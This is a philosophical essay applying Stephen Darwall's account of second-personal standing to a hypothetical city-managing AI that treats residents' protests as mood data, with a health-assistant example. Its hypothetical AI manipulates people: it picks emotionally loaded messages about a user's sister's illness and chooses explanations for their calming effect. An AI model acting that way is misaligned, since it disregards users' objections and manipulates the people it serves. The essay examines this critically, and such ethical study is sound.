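# Second-personal standing and AI that manages people instead of addressing them

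## The question and the terms it needs

Second-personal standing is the authority one person has to make a demand of another and hold them to account for meeting it. The idea comes from Stephen Darwall, an American moral philosopher at Yale University, who counts this authority as part of every person's dignity. Darwall developed the idea for relations between human beings. An AI system can predict how people will act, choose its actions by their effects on those people, and in principle treat them very well without ever being accountable to them, which raises the question of whether it would wrong them by doing so.

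### A test case: perfect service

Suppose an AI system runs a city's public services. It sets the bus timetables, assigns school places and doctors, and guides residents' own choices through which options it shows them and when it makes suggestions. Suppose also that it is right about what is good for them, whatever the best account of a good life turns out to be. Residents are healthier and happier than they would be under any other arrangement.

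The system handles protest oddly. When a resident writes that it had no business moving her to a different doctor, it treats her letter as evidence of her mood. It may send a calming message, wait for the weekend, or even give her the old doctor back if it predicts that she will be better off that way. It never considers whether she was entitled to object. This report calls such treatment "perfect service".

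The resident's complaint cannot be that the system harms her, because the case stipulates that it does not. This holds even if choosing for oneself is part of living well. Darwall (2006) points out in *The Value of Autonomy and Autonomy of the Will* that a utilitarian can count autonomy as a benefit, either because people tend to know what will please them or, as John Stuart Mill seems to have thought, because running one's own life is itself part of happiness. An AI that is right about the resident's good has already counted the value to her of choosing, and it leaves the choice of doctor to her whenever choosing is worth more to her than having the better doctor. Real systems would make mistakes, but the case leaves them out to see whether anything is still wrong without them.

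She might say instead that she is unfree. How true this is depends on details such as whether she can refuse the new doctor or whether the system's influence bypasses her judgement. Some philosophers would call her unfree simply because she lives under a power she does not control, a condition Philip Pettit calls domination.

Or she might say that nobody answers to her. She put an objection to someone, or thought she did, and the reply treated her annoyance instead of answering the objection. She could have this complaint and still be free, since the system might let her see any doctor in the city but record her letter as a reading of her mood. A prisoner whose judges heard his defence and gave him their reasons for convicting him is unfree but doesn't have this complaint, because the people who took away his liberty answered him. From here on, the subject is the complaint that nobody answers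 to her.

Her complaint is peculiar because nothing the system could give her would settle it. If she gets her old doctor back, it will be because of the forecast, and her demand will have counted only as an input to it. A sceptic will suspect that a complaint is unimportant if no improvement in her life could resolve it. The sceptic may be right, but no one can tell until the complaint is stated more exactly.

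### Demands and answers

In her letter, the resident claims that the choice of doctor was hers to make. She turns this claim into a demand when she puts it to somebody and requires them to act on it. In *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint*, Darwall (2007) explains a moral right to something as the standing, as an individual, to demand it of others and the authority to hold them accountable if they withhold it. With this standing, the resident could insist on compensation, waive it, or forgive whoever moved her. A sympathetic neighbour could agree that the move was wrong but could not forgive it on her behalf.

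Standing to make a demand is different from the power to enforce it, and from other people's recognition of that standing. A mugger can force her to hand over her wallet but has no standing to demand it. If the whole city ignores her letter, she still has as much standing as before.

The other party in the relation is accountable to the resident, which means owing her a response to her demand as a demand, though not necessarily obedience. In Darwall's words, the other party is answerable "if not for compliance, then at least to give consideration or something similar". A clinic manager who reads her letter, decides that she is mistaken and tells her his actual reason has answered her. An AI that restores her old doctor because her mood has dipped has not answered her, because it is responding to her mood rather than to her demand.

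The manager addresses the resident by giving her a reason and treating her as a person who can judge and reject it. The AI manages her. It predicts and influences her to bring about her conduct or her calm, and it treats her objections as information. This resembles what P. F. Strawson called the objective attitude, in which one sees a person as something to be handled. Darwall illustrated the difference in an interview with Richard Marshall for the magazine *3:AM*. He explained that by agreeing to the interview, he had given Marshall the standing to send him questions with the expectation, "not just the prediction", that he would answer them. To expect something *of* someone is to regard them as answerable for doing it, which prediction does not require. The AI in the city predicts the resident's behavior very well, but it expects nothing of her in this sense and does not regard her as entitled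 to expect anything of it.

Someone can be polite to people and still be managing them instead of addressing them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Respect* (2003) gives the example of a teenager who disdains adults but behaves respectfully towards a friend's parents as part of a scheme to get the car. Her respectful behaviour is a way of manipulating them.

Darwall thinks that even someone who sincerely behaves well can fail to respect people as persons. He imagines someone who scrupulously avoids stepping on other people's feet, and who may treat the rule against it as weightier than any other consideration, but who denies that anybody has the authority to demand that he follow it. On Darwall's view, this man does not respect people as persons because he recognises nothing that any of them could claim from him. The AI in the city looks like this man on a very large scale. But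 the man has to understand what being answerable is in order to deny that he is answerable, and it is an open question whether an AI understands that.

### Two kinds of respect

Darwall's interest in the subject goes back to his 1977 paper "Two Kinds of Respect", which Lingle calls "hugely influential" in *Rethinking Respect*. The paper starts from the puzzle that many people believe both that everyone is entitled to respect and that only some people deserve it. Darwall's solution was that the word "respect" names two attitudes.

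Appraisal respect is esteem for someone's merits, whether as a person or in some pursuit. It comes in degrees, and people can earn it and lose it. Recognition respect is a disposition to give proper weight to some fact about the thing one respects when deciding what to do, and to act accordingly. Someone can respect a friend's decision in this way by letting the friend make it, without thinking it a good one. The puzzle goes away because everyone can be entitled to recognition respect as a person while deserving very different amounts of esteem.

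The resident is asking for recognition respect. The system would not give her that by assuring her that it rates her judgement highly, and she does not need to show that her old doctor was better.

But recognition respect in the 1977 sense is a very broad category. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, quotes two of Darwall's examples, a boxer who respects his opponent's left hook and an adventurer who respects the rapids of the Colorado. Each would be in danger if he ignored the thing he respects, but he owes it nothing. The AI respects the resident's protests in the same way. A defender of the AI can add that it also gives great weight to her being a person, with plans of her own, some pride, and a dislike of pushy officials, and that it shapes its services around this. By the letter of the 1977 definition, it then arguably respects her as a person.

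According to Almotahari, Darwall himself objected in 2006 that one could satisfy the definition outside any second-personal relation, merely by registering that someone is a person. One might defend the definition by saying that the *proper* weight to give a person includes answering her demands. That seems fair, but the account then depends entirely on the word "proper", and we would still have to explain what demands are and why they call for an answer.

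Darwall introduced that explanation in a 2004 address to the American Philosophical Association and gave the full theory in his book *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006). He had come to think that a better account of respect needed a second-person standpoint, the perspective two parties take up when they make and acknowledge claims on each other's conduct and will. In the address, he illustrated this with a scene from the film *The Blues Brothers* and the example of Aretha Franklin. The review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews said the book was new in not starting from an individual deciding what to do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of Darwall's view, respecting people means acknowledging them directly as equals with the authority to address moral demands to us.

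Lingle objects to the 1977 distinction on the grounds that Darwall never explains why both attitudes are kinds of *respect*, so they may share only the name. Lingle instead takes one form of respect as basic: valuing someone's perspective, trying to see things from it, and being open to its influence. Respect for persons as such derives from this basic form and is largely a matter of how one behaves. Both sides in the dispute over perfect service could use this proposal. If respect for persons is mostly behaviour, an AI that behaves faultlessly has little to apologise for. But being open to the influence of someone's perspective requires more than modelling it accurately, so a system that studies the resident's point of view only to predict her falls short of the basic form.

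### Dignity

Darwall puts the authority to make demands at the centre of dignity, but other writers use the word differently. Nuñez Hernández and Lundgren, in *Philosophy of AI*, note that philosophers have not agreed on a definition and that the word meant social status until some point between the 1830s and the 1850s. On the most common reading, Immanuel Kant used it to mean a worth above any price, which all persons have as rational beings and cannot lose by behaving badly. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) defines dignity as an especially weighty form of recognition respect, which others owe to an entity because they have collectively given it the status of a person.

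The difference matters to the resident. If dignity is rank, perfect service need not lower hers. If it is worth, the system might be said to honour it by sparing no effort for her, much as a museum can treat a painting as priceless without owing it a reply. Kantians will answer that a person's worth, unlike a painting's, limits what others may do to her, which brings them some way towards Darwall. Darwall told Marshall that Kant comes close in places to the view Kant ought to have held, that dignity is the standing of any moral agent to "exact respect". He granted that even those passages can be read as saying that people have to merit it. If dignity is this kind of standing, ignoring the resident's demand bears directly on her dignity, whatever else the system does for her. From here on, "dignity" has Darwall's sense unless otherwise noted.

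### What the argument has to show

Few writers have applied these ideas to AI, and those who have were mostly pursuing other questions. Almotahari argues that present chatbots cannot make genuine assertions because they lack the respect for a listener that cooperative conversation requires. The argument uses the 1977 definition, and a note invites readers who share Darwall's later criticism to amend it. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* is mainly about the terms on which to treat AI systems as persons. *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity*, by van der Rijt, Coelho Mollo and Vaassen (2025; published in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy* in February 2026), comes closest to the resident's complaint. They apply an account of dignity like Darwall's to chatbots, which in their view lack the capacities that genuine respect between persons requires. But they locate the offence in the users' failure of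 self-respect when they behave towards a chatbot as they would towards a moral agent. An AI that runs a city raises a different problem, since the residents may understand what it is.

Anyone who presses the resident's complaint therefore has to build much of the argument, which needs four claims. The first is that people have the standing to make demands, and have it for some reason other than the good it does them. Otherwise, a system that had correctly worked out their good would have nothing left to recognise. The second is that managing people fails to recognise that standing, which is far from obvious, because people who respect each other often manage each other. The third is that the benefits of being managed do not make up for this failure. The fourth is that an AI is the kind of thing that can fail in this way. A river that floods the resident's house does not disrespect her. If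 the system is more like the river than like the clinic manager, then either nobody has failed her or the people who put it in charge have.

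## How a demand gives a reason: Darwall's account of dignity

The resident's complaint is sound only if people have the standing to make demands, and have it for some reason other than the good it does them. Darwall's case for this standing begins with the example of a man stepping on your foot.

### The foot

Darwall describes two ways you might give the man a reason to move. The first is to get him to see that you are in pain. If he sympathises, he will regard your pain as something bad that he is well placed to stop. A bystander who could pull him away would have the same reason to act. Philosophers call such a reason agent-neutral, because one can state it without referring to the person who has it. You need not speak to the man, since a grimace would be enough if he noticed it, and he would not be taking anything on your authority.

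Or you could demand that he move off your foot. You might do this as the person whose foot it is, as a member of a moral community whose members demand that people keep off each other's feet, or as both. Your demand gives him an agent-relative reason, one that concerns what he is doing to you. He can accept this reason only if he accepts that you have the authority to make the demand, and he must then also accept that you will have grounds for complaint if he doesn't move.

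The two kinds of reason can differ even when autonomy itself is what people care about. Darwall shows this by adapting a standard example in ethics. Suppose you are about to interfere with Ann's choices, and Ben is about to interfere with Carl's. Seeing you do it would shock Ben so much that he would leave Carl alone, so there will be one interference whatever you do. Ann's claim on you still gives you a reason to leave her alone, although holding back would make no difference if interference were simply a bad thing to minimize. An AI that put an enormous value on autonomy and kept violations of it across the city as rare as possible would still have overlooked the reason that Ann's claim gives.

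A reason can be agent-relative without being second-personal, as in the earlier example of the man who carefully avoids stepping on people's feet but answers to nobody. A demand makes a claim on your conduct, whereas advice is meant to change your beliefs about what you have reason to do. If a friend tells you that you should see a doctor, you can weigh her opinion by how reliable she is.

The difference between advice and demands matters for anyone who knows better than other people. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz holds, roughly, that someone has authority over you if you would do better at what you have reason to do by following their directions than by using your own judgement. Stern (2014), in *Darwall on Second-Personal Ethics*, reports Darwall's counterexample of an expert in Chinese cooking. You would cook a much better meal by doing what the expert tells you, but the expert cannot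 insist that you do it. Similarly, the resident may have an excellent reason to take the city AI's advice about doctors, but this gives the AI no authority over her.

### Four notions in a circle

Darwall defines his central notions in terms of one another. In slightly simplified form, his definitions are:

- Someone has practical authority over another person if that person has a second-personal reason to comply with her valid demands and is responsible to her for doing so.
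- A person is responsible, or accountable, to someone who has the authority to make a valid demand of him, which thereby gives him a second-personal reason to comply.
- A valid demand is one that lies within the authority of the person making it, and that gives the other person a second-personal reason to comply and some responsibility to her for complying.
- A second-personal reason is one that consists in, or comes from, a valid demand by someone with this authority, to whom the agent is accountable for complying.

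The definitions are deliberately circular. They resemble "debt", "debtor" and "creditor", which nobody could explain one at a time to someone with no idea of owing. Darwall infers that a conclusion containing any of the four notions cannot follow from premises that contain none of them. In particular, describing a desirable state of the world cannot by itself establish that anyone has a right or an obligation.

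A utilitarian can accept this and still hold that people have the authority to demand that everyone maximise happiness, but she has to argue for that authority separately, because the value of happiness doesn't establish it. Darwall also thinks that some "oughts" don't involve authority. Reason requires you not to contradict what follows from things you know, but nobody has the standing to demand this of you unless something else gives them that standing, such as an agreement to work out a problem together.

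If Darwall is right, a forecast of the resident's welfare could be complete and correct without implying that the system owes her an answer. It also couldn't show that the system doesn't owe her one, so the system's critics and defenders both have to argue about authority directly.

To explain why it matters that people can claim what they have a right to, even if they would get it anyway, Darwall draws on the American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, who wrote that "it is claiming that gives rights their special moral significance". Feinberg thought that being able to claim things lets people look others in the eye and feel that they are in some basic way anyone's equal. The remark about feeling is weaker support than it seems, since a sufficiently skilful system could produce that feeling in residents by other means. Darwall's theory needs the other part of Feinberg's thought, that people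 who can claim things *are* equals in some respect, whether or not they feel it.

### What address takes for granted

You might also get the man off your foot by threatening to stamp on his. Schaab explains in *Kant and the Second Person* that Darwall calls this "goading", which means influencing someone through things he already wants or fears. A threat would work just as well if you had no authority. Holding him accountable, by contrast, means trying to influence him by getting him to appreciate, freely and rationally, that your demand is legitimate.

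To make a demand of someone, you have to assume that he can be moved by recognising your authority, and not only by fear of what you will do if he refuses. Lerm (2015), in *Moral reasons of our own*, discusses this assumption as "Pufendorf's Point", after the seventeenth-century German jurist Samuel Pufendorf. On Darwall's view, a law can carry a penalty and still make a demand, so long as the penalty is a way of holding people responsible for obeying and the law's claim to their obedience rests on something other than fear.

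The other assumption, Fichte's Point, comes from the German philosopher J. G. Fichte. In the *Foundations of Natural Right*, published in 1796 and 1797, he developed the idea of a summons, which Giladi (2023) loosely defines as "the call to limit one's freedom through the recognition of another free agent". A summons works only if its recipient takes it up, and she can decline. Fichte's Point is that someone who addresses a demand is trying to direct another person's will through that person's own free choice. If you shove the man off your foot instead, you move him without directing his will.

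These are different, as the case of a hypnotist who implants a sincere belief in her authority shows. Her victim obeys because he thinks she is entitled to his obedience, which is the motive Pufendorf asked for, but she has bypassed his choice instead of appealing to it.

Anyone who makes a demand assumes the other person has what Darwall calls second-personal competence, the ability to recognize whether a demand is legitimate and to act on it because it is. A demand addressed to a landslide makes no sense, because a landslide cannot do either.

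### From address to equality

Darwall thinks that these two assumptions commit people who make demands to much more than they may have intended. Schaab retells the foot example with a woman called Bella and a man called Arnold, who is standing on her foot. With their help, the argument runs as follows:

1. When Bella demands that Arnold move, she presupposes that she has the authority to demand this and that he is accountable to her for doing it.
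2. Because she is holding him accountable and not goading him, she presupposes that he can comply out of recognition of her authority and by his own free choice.
3. To comply in that way, he must be able to make the same demand of himself, and to blame himself if he stays put. Otherwise her authority would reach him only as pressure from outside.
4. He can do this only from a point of view that the two of them share, from which both can see that he ought to move.
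5. Nothing qualifies either of them to take up this point of view except being able to make demands and respond to them. Each must therefore credit the other, and everyone else who has this ability, with the same basic authority.

Darwall uses "dignity" to mean the equal authority in the last step. He only outlines which demands this authority lets people make. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, people may demand compliance with principles that no free and rational person could reasonably reject, and an imagined agreement among equals would determine those principles.

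Equality in this sense is compatible with rank. In *Autonomy and the Second Person Within*, Korsgaard (2007) explains that on Darwall's view an officer commands a soldier as a person who happens to be under her command. They share a standpoint from which both can see that his position gives him a reason to obey. He does not share her military authority, but they both have the authority of members of the moral community, and this limits what she can reasonably order him to do.

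The argument is most ambitious when the superior is God. Stern sets it against a challenge from Elizabeth Anscombe, who argued that the idea of moral obligation rests on a divine lawgiver in whom most people no longer believe. Darwall agrees with the old view that obligation involves somebody's authority, but he thinks it incoherent to say that God alone has it. Suppose God holds a sinner accountable for disobedience. For this to be more than a threat from someone very powerful, the sinner must be able to see the command as legitimate and hold himself accountable for breaking it. But holding someone accountable takes authority, so the sinner already has some of the authority that was supposed to be God's alone. If his competence is what qualifies him, other competent people have it too. God might still be wiser than everyone else, and might have a special authority to give orders, as the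 officer does, but he could not be the only one with the authority to hold people to account.

This argument does not depend on how wise or good the superior is, so it would apply equally to a benevolent AI that issued orders and held people to them, though it is not clear that it would apply to a manager that makes no demands.

### What an AI could take away

The resident could lose all power to enforce her demands. If the system ran the courts, the complaints office and the clinic, no one could make it do anything.

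It could also refuse to recognise her standing, and could make other people less likely to recognise it. Clerks who spend years watching the system record letters of protest as readings of mood might start to see them that way too.

But on Darwall's account, perfect service would not destroy the resident's dignity or her standing. Kong (2015), in *The Space Between Second-Personal Respect and Rational Care*, quotes Darwall's remark that "[e]qual dignity is nothing anyone can bestow". Darwall concludes from this that nobody can remove it through disrespect either. The resident's complaint even depends on her standing, since she could not object that the system had disregarded it if she had none.

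If standing depends on competence, someone may be able to undermine a person's standing indirectly, by destroying her competence. Stern reports that Darwall derives from his theory a duty not to take away anyone's ability to hold herself responsible, though other considerations may outweigh it. Drugging the residents into permanent contentment would violate that duty.

Preventing people from ever developing the ability would have much the same result. In a note, Darwall observes that adults can help children acquire second-personal standing by treating them as if they already had it. Parents do this when they ask a four-year-old to explain herself, and perhaps when they apologise to her. If a system always managed a child and never asked her to explain herself, she might grow up less able to make demands or judge them. That would be a much deeper loss than having a letter go unanswered, though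 this is speculation about how children develop, based on Darwall's passing remark.

### Whether the authority begins within one person

Korsgaard, a Kantian philosopher at Harvard, regards Darwall's idea of second-personal reasons as an important advance but denies that authority requires a demand from somebody else. When you notice a temptation, you can ask yourself whether to act on it. If you decide against it, you have given yourself an order, and you are accountable to yourself if you disobey. Anyone who can reflect in this way already has what she calls "a second-personal voice within".

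Darwall answers with the "naive practical reasoner", who treats his desires as perceptions of what is valuable, works out which states of affairs are best, and tries to bring them about. He acts for reasons but never lays down a law for himself. If such a person is possible, people can deliberate without encountering any authority, and will discover it only in dealing with one another. Korsgaard replies that a will that merely took direction from values it perceived would be controlled by something alien to it, and she doubts that reasons of this kind make sense at all. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews also thinks Darwall overreaches, because Darwall would have to show that the naive reasoner is possible, which many Kantians will doubt.

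The AI in the city resembles the naive reasoner because it ranks outcomes and pursues the best ones. A Kantian would say this doesn't prove that such a reasoner is possible, since a machine could do all this without acting for reasons.

Pauer-Studer (2010), in *The Moral Standpoint*, questions whether the two sides disagree about much. Kant's categorical imperative tells people to act only on principles that they could will everyone to follow. Applying it already involves considering what others could accept, and Darwall names no further principle for second-personal reasoning to use. She uses Kant's example of a man whose prince orders him, on pain of death, to give false evidence against an honourable person. Others can blame the man for giving in only because he ought to have refused, and he can work out by himself that he ought to refuse.

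Schaab defends Darwall by arguing that he never meant to exclude the first person. On this reading, Darwall regards the second-person standpoint as a version of the first-person one, and rejects only accounts that leave out a person's place among others who can hold her to account. More important for the resident, Korsgaard grants that the voice within shows only that I owe it *to myself* to treat you in a certain way, and that we need the second-personal reason to show that I owe it *to you*. A conscientious system that followed only its own inner law might treat the resident exactly as it should without thinking that it owed her anything.

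### Whether demands create obligations or report them

It is presumably wrong for someone to stand on your foot even if you say nothing. *Rights and the second-person standpoint* uses cases like this to pose a dilemma for Darwall, who says that demands give people reasons they would not otherwise have had, and that all moral obligation is second-personal in this way. If the person on your foot has no obligation until you speak, Darwall's account makes wrongdoing depend absurdly on whether the victim complains in time. If he already has one, your demand seems only to inform him of it, as advice would. The paper rejects two ways out, one based on Kant's notion of a regulative ideal and the other on Michael Thompson's notion of "bipolar" obligations, which one person owes to another in particular.

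Darwall's defenders reply that the reason comes from the authority to make the demand, whether or not anyone uses it. Stern gives the example of slave owners, who had an obligation not to own slaves even where no one around them demanded that they stop, because the demand would have been legitimate. Conversely, ordinary Germans had no obligation to persecute Jews, whatever their government demanded. Oliver Sensen objected that claiming something does not by itself create an obligation. Schaab similarly replies that Darwall never said it did, because Darwall holds that only demands that pass Kant's test have authority.

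This seems the right way to read Darwall, but if some demands are always "in force" without anyone uttering them, it is harder to say who is making them. Darwall's answer is the moral community. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews asks whether there is any such speaker. When three strangers on a street think "we are in a snowstorm", their "we" means only that each of them is in a snowstorm. By contrast, two people can be playing patty-cake only if both think they are, and a "we" of this second kind might make promises or demands. It is far from clear that humanity as a whole is such a "we".

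Others have asked what the demand adds. If treading on your foot already violates your right, that right may fully explain the wrong. According to Stern, Darwall replies that this explanation would leave out the disrespect for your authority. R. Jay Wallace has argued that one person can wrong another without flouting any demand. Darwall replies that Wallace still gives the victim a special basis for complaint, and that such a complaint implies the authority to demand better treatment.

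The resident can accept most of this. The choice of doctor was already hers, so moving her would have been wrong even without her letter. But in writing it she used her authority to object, and a system that treats the letter as data about her mood disregards that authority too.

### Whether equality follows

Gary Watson has objected that Darwall's premises do not entail his conclusion, and Lerm finds the criticism convincing. The last step of the argument above does seem to have a gap. A clerk who arrives late and docks her own pay, as the company's rules require, is holding herself accountable, but on the company's authority. It doesn't follow that she has any authority to make demands of the company. The sinner might likewise blame himself on God's authority.

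A defender of Darwall could reply that the clerk accepts the rules as binding only if she can see why someone in her position should follow them. She makes that judgement as a person and not as a clerk, so the company has to be able to justify its rules to her. This reply supports the claim that she is entitled to a justification, but not the stronger claim that she is an equal source of demands. Even the weaker claim would matter a good deal to the resident, who never got a justification.

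Even a valid argument of this form would show only what people must assume when they make demands, and assumptions can be false. The culture of duelling had its own demands and ways of calling men to account, but the reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews observes that someone who learns he has behaved in an ungentlemanly way makes no error in thinking "so what?" Darwall needs to explain why no one may dismiss morality in the same way. He answers that second-personal reasons fit the leading theories of what reasons are, so there is no more ground to doubt them than to doubt other reasons for acting. Lerm is not persuaded, and thinks that moral realism, on which moral reasons exist independently of anyone's authority, explains the practice of holding people accountable better than Darwall's theory.

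The reviewer also asks what mistake a person would make by opting out of making and answering demands altogether, like Rousseau's solitary walker. Darwall thinks that such a person would fail to appreciate reasons that the rest of us can see. The reviewer wonders why we should not call him a different kind of agent instead, just as we do not consider a red oak defective because it cannot move about or feel.

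These objections leave Darwall with a conditional result. If people make demands of one another and mean them as more than threats, they have to treat each other as able to judge those demands, and perhaps as equals. This condition hardly limits the result for human beings, since nearly everyone makes such demands every day, but it could limit it severely for an agent that has never made such a demand.

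### People who cannot make demands

If dignity is the authority that comes with competence, it is unclear what Darwall can say about infants or adults with severe cognitive impairments. Kong finds some passages in which every person has a dignity that no incapacity can disturb, and others in which dignity is an authority that only competent people have. She thinks that Darwall, on balance, holds the second view, and that it leaves people without that competence with care for their welfare instead of respect.

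Darwall suggests that trustees can make demands on behalf of those who cannot make their own. Kong doubts that Darwall is entitled to this, because he ties authority so closely to competence. Darwall acknowledges the difficulty in a note, where he calls one of his own statements about dignity "too crude as it stands", since we think that we owe respect to children, people with mental disabilities and other animals, including respect for their wishes. He mentions Christie Hartley's work as a way to account for the claims of disabled people within a theory like his.

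Kong's concern is partly legal. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 presumes that people can make their own decisions. It tests capacity for a particular decision at a particular time, and it encourages people to take part in decisions that others make in their best interests. Kong writes that judges have nevertheless tended to apply standards like Darwall's, with some worrying results. She proposes a different idea of competence, on which people can owe each other second-personal respect in unequal relationships where one depends on the other.

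O'Connor (2023), in *Empowerment Respect*, gives an example that Darwall's theory handles badly. Sesha Kittay, the daughter of the philosopher Eva Kittay, has severe intellectual disabilities. After a bath, a staff member at the centre where she lives wheeled her into the hallway wrapped only in a towel. The director was appalled. She had seen institutions where staff marched naked men into washrooms and hosed them down. Sesha was probably neither cold nor embarrassed, and she could not have demanded anything, yet it is hard to deny that the staff had failed to respect her. O'Connor proposes that respecting someone means supporting her power among other people, through her reputation, role and moral authority, whether or not she can hold anyone accountable or knows she is being respected.

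Darwall could accept that there are several kinds of respect and that his theory explains only one of them. This would save the theory but limit the case it can make against perfect service. A resident with advanced dementia might get faultless care from the system, and she would then have no complaint under the argument from address, although she might under O'Connor's account. If the system decides who is competent, it also decides whose objections it has to answer, so the competent residents would have reason to worry too.

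## Addressing a person and managing a person

People who respect each other also manage each other. A wife waits until her husband has eaten before she brings up money, and a host seats two quarrelling cousins at opposite ends of the table. If such tact is compatible with respect, perhaps a system that manages a whole city can respect its residents too. P. F. Strawson, an Oxford philosopher, described the contrast between addressing a person and managing one in a lecture on free will, and Darwall later drew on it.

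### Strawson's two attitudes

Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) starts from how much people care about the attitudes that other people's actions show. If someone treads on your hand by accident while trying to help you, it may hurt as much as if they had done it out of contempt, but you won't resent it in the same way. Strawson calls resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and the like reactive attitudes. They rest on a demand that others show us some goodwill, or at least not disregard us. Schaab quotes Darwall's remark that blame and resentment come with "an implicit RSVP", because they call on the other person to respond.

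Some pleas remove resentment by changing how we see the injury. "He didn't know" and "he was pushed" show that he meant no harm, but they leave him as answerable as ever. Someone who says "He's only a child" is asking us to see the person differently and stop making the usual demand of him. We then tend to take the objective attitude and see him as someone "to be managed or handled or cured or trained".

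The objective attitude need not be cold. Strawson thinks it can include pity and even some kinds of love, though not resentment, gratitude or the love that two adults feel for each other. If your attitude to someone is wholly objective, you can fight him or talk to him, but you can't quarrel with him and can only pretend to reason with him. An AI that manages a city could therefore be devoted to its residents and chat with them all day while its attitude to them stayed wholly objective.

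Strawson thinks civilised people have no alternative to this attitude when a severe disorder puts someone beyond ordinary relationships. He also thinks we can take it towards normal adults for a while, to escape the strain of involvement, to help us make policy, or out of curiosity. A nurse whose patient has shouted at her all night may do better to think about his medication than his rudeness.

He does deny that the objective attitude could be the only one we have. He asks whether people should give up resentment and gratitude if they came to believe in determinism, roughly the thesis that earlier causes fix everything anyone does. He answers that human beings could not do it, because their commitment to ordinary relationships runs too deep and the result would be isolation. If they somehow had the choice, they could make it rationally only by weighing what human life would gain or lose.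 He adds that when we do take the objective attitude to somebody, it is never because we have discovered that causes fixed his behaviour, since that might be true of everyone's. By this argument, however well the system can forecast what the resident will do, that does not put her among the people whom others may simply handle.

The rest of Strawson's answer helps her less. An AI doesn't need company, so it could keep up the objective attitude indefinitely. Appealing to gains and losses to human life is also risky for her, since perfect service is stipulated to be good for people on any such measure. McGeer (2014) even reads Strawson's position as "avowedly consequentialist", which would mean that results ultimately justify our practices of holding people responsible. Strawson does insist that these practices express our nature and don't just regulate behaviour. But that point concerns what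 people would lose by giving them up, and the resident wants to know what the system does to *her*.

### Being cured for one's own good

Three writers who were not concerned with machines tried to explain what is wrong with being managed for one's own benefit. C. S. Lewis, in *The Humanitarian Theory of Punishment* (1949), attacked the view that courts should punish only to cure criminals or deter others. He argued that as long as a sentence is supposed to be deserved, anyone may judge it simply as a human being, as juries in eighteenth-century England did when they refused to convict because they found the penalties too cruel. But if the only question is whether a treatment works, only experts can judge it, and their sciences have no concept of rights or justice. They will answer anyone who protests that the treatment is unjust with statistics showing that it cures people. The treatment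 continues until the experts end it or the patient learns to fake a recovery.

Lewis's argument fits the resident's case because, for most of it, he assumed that these experts meant well. Much of it depends on the cures being compulsory and on desert, which he thinks is the only link between punishment and justice. Neither arises in her case, and nobody moves a patient to another doctor because she deserves it. But one of his points needs neither. He argues that a treatment can be criticised only on technical grounds, "never by men as men and on grounds of justice", and this is why the resident's letter fails to register with the system.

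Herbert Morris, an American legal philosopher, made a related argument in "Persons and Punishment" (1968). According to *The Right to Punishment*, a set of class notes from Pomona College, Morris compared a society that punishes wrongdoers with one that gives them therapy. He held that people have a right to be treated as persons, which involves respecting their choices. He concluded that they have a right to be punished, because punishment respects their choices and therapy does not. Another set of Pomona notes adds that Morris thought some system for regulating behaviour was inevitable. He was comparing two ways of controlling people, and the resident can do the same, since she has never asked to live without rules.

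Isaiah Berlin argued in *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958) that if Kant is right that people create their own values, then a reformer who manipulates them towards goals that he can see and they cannot is treating them "as objects without wills of their own", even if he does it for their benefit. Berlin allowed that overriding someone's wishes may sometimes benefit her. But he warned against making her objections disappear by claiming that she isn't being overridden at all, because her "real" self wants what she is being given. He called this a "monstrous impersonation". A system with a detailed model of what a user would want on reflection could easily do the same, which would leave it with no objection to consider.

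### Claim or data

Lewis, Berlin and Morris were mainly worried about governments and reformers with power over people. To find out whether managing people is wrong even when no force is involved, we need a way to recognise it in something as mild as a text message. A workable test is whether the sender treats a person's objection as a claim to answer or as data about them.

An objection counts only as data if it affects what the manager does solely by changing the manager's estimates of what will happen. It counts as a claim if the person has standing on the matter and her objection is itself a reason to comply or to answer her. One can tell which it is by asking whether her objection would still make a difference if the estimates stayed the same.

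In a hypothetical example, a health assistant on a woman's phone can send her one of three messages to get her to exercise. It predicts that message A has a 30% chance of working, B 45% and C 60%. The assistant sends C, which mentions her sister's illness, and she tells it to stop.

Suppose first that the assistant is a managing system. It treats her reply as a sign that C has started to annoy her, lowers its estimate for C to 40%, and switches to B. She gets what she asked for. But if it had lowered the estimate only to 50%, it would have kept sending C. Her objection stops the message only if it lowers the estimate by more than 15 percentage points. It might even raise the estimate, if people who reply angrily tend to be those the message has moved.

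| New estimate for C after she objects | Managing system | Answering system |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | Switches to B | Drops C, or tells her why it will not |
| 50% | Keeps C | Drops C, or tells her why it will not |
| 65% | Keeps C | Drops C, or tells her why it will not |

If the estimate falls to 40% and the answering system complies, the woman cannot tell the two systems apart, and this could go on for years. The systems differ in what they would have done if the numbers had been different.

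Making the managing system kinder doesn't change this. Suppose it lowers a message's score for the distress it causes, and C starts at 50%. If one woman's distress takes off 10 points, C falls to 40% and the system switches to B. If a calmer woman's distress takes off 2 points, C falls only to 48% and she keeps getting messages about her sister. Both women object to the same kind of message and have equal standing, but the calmer one still receives it because she is calmer.

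A system with a fixed rule against sending anything a user has refused would pass the test, because the rule would stop C at every estimate. But the company might have adopted the rule only because users who feel ignored delete the app. In that case the system resembles Darwall's man who carefully avoids stepping on other people's feet but answers to nobody. So although failing the test shows that a system treats objections only as data, passing it does not prove that the system recognises anyone's authority.

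A system that answers her can also learn from what she writes. If she says the message makes her cry, the system should take that into account. It can also refuse her request, for example by saying that it will mention the illness once more because her doctor wants her to know the condition runs in families. She can argue with that, provided it is the system's actual reason. If the system picked the explanation from a list because it was most likely to calm her, it is managing her again. Some things are hers to decide, arguably including whether her phone brings up her sister, and for these a polite refusal with reasons may not be enough.

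### Whether prediction alone wrongs her

The assistant may have slighted her before she objected, just by calculating that her sister's illness would sway her. Philosophers disagree about whether a belief can wrong the person it is about. Rima Basu argues in *What We Epistemically Owe to Each Other* (2019) that our demand to be treated well covers what people believe about us as well as what they do. In an example from Basu and Mark Schroeder, a man who has stayed sober for months comes home smelling of wine that someone else spilled on him. His partner concludes that he has been drinking. Her evidence is good, but he may still feel she owes him an apology.

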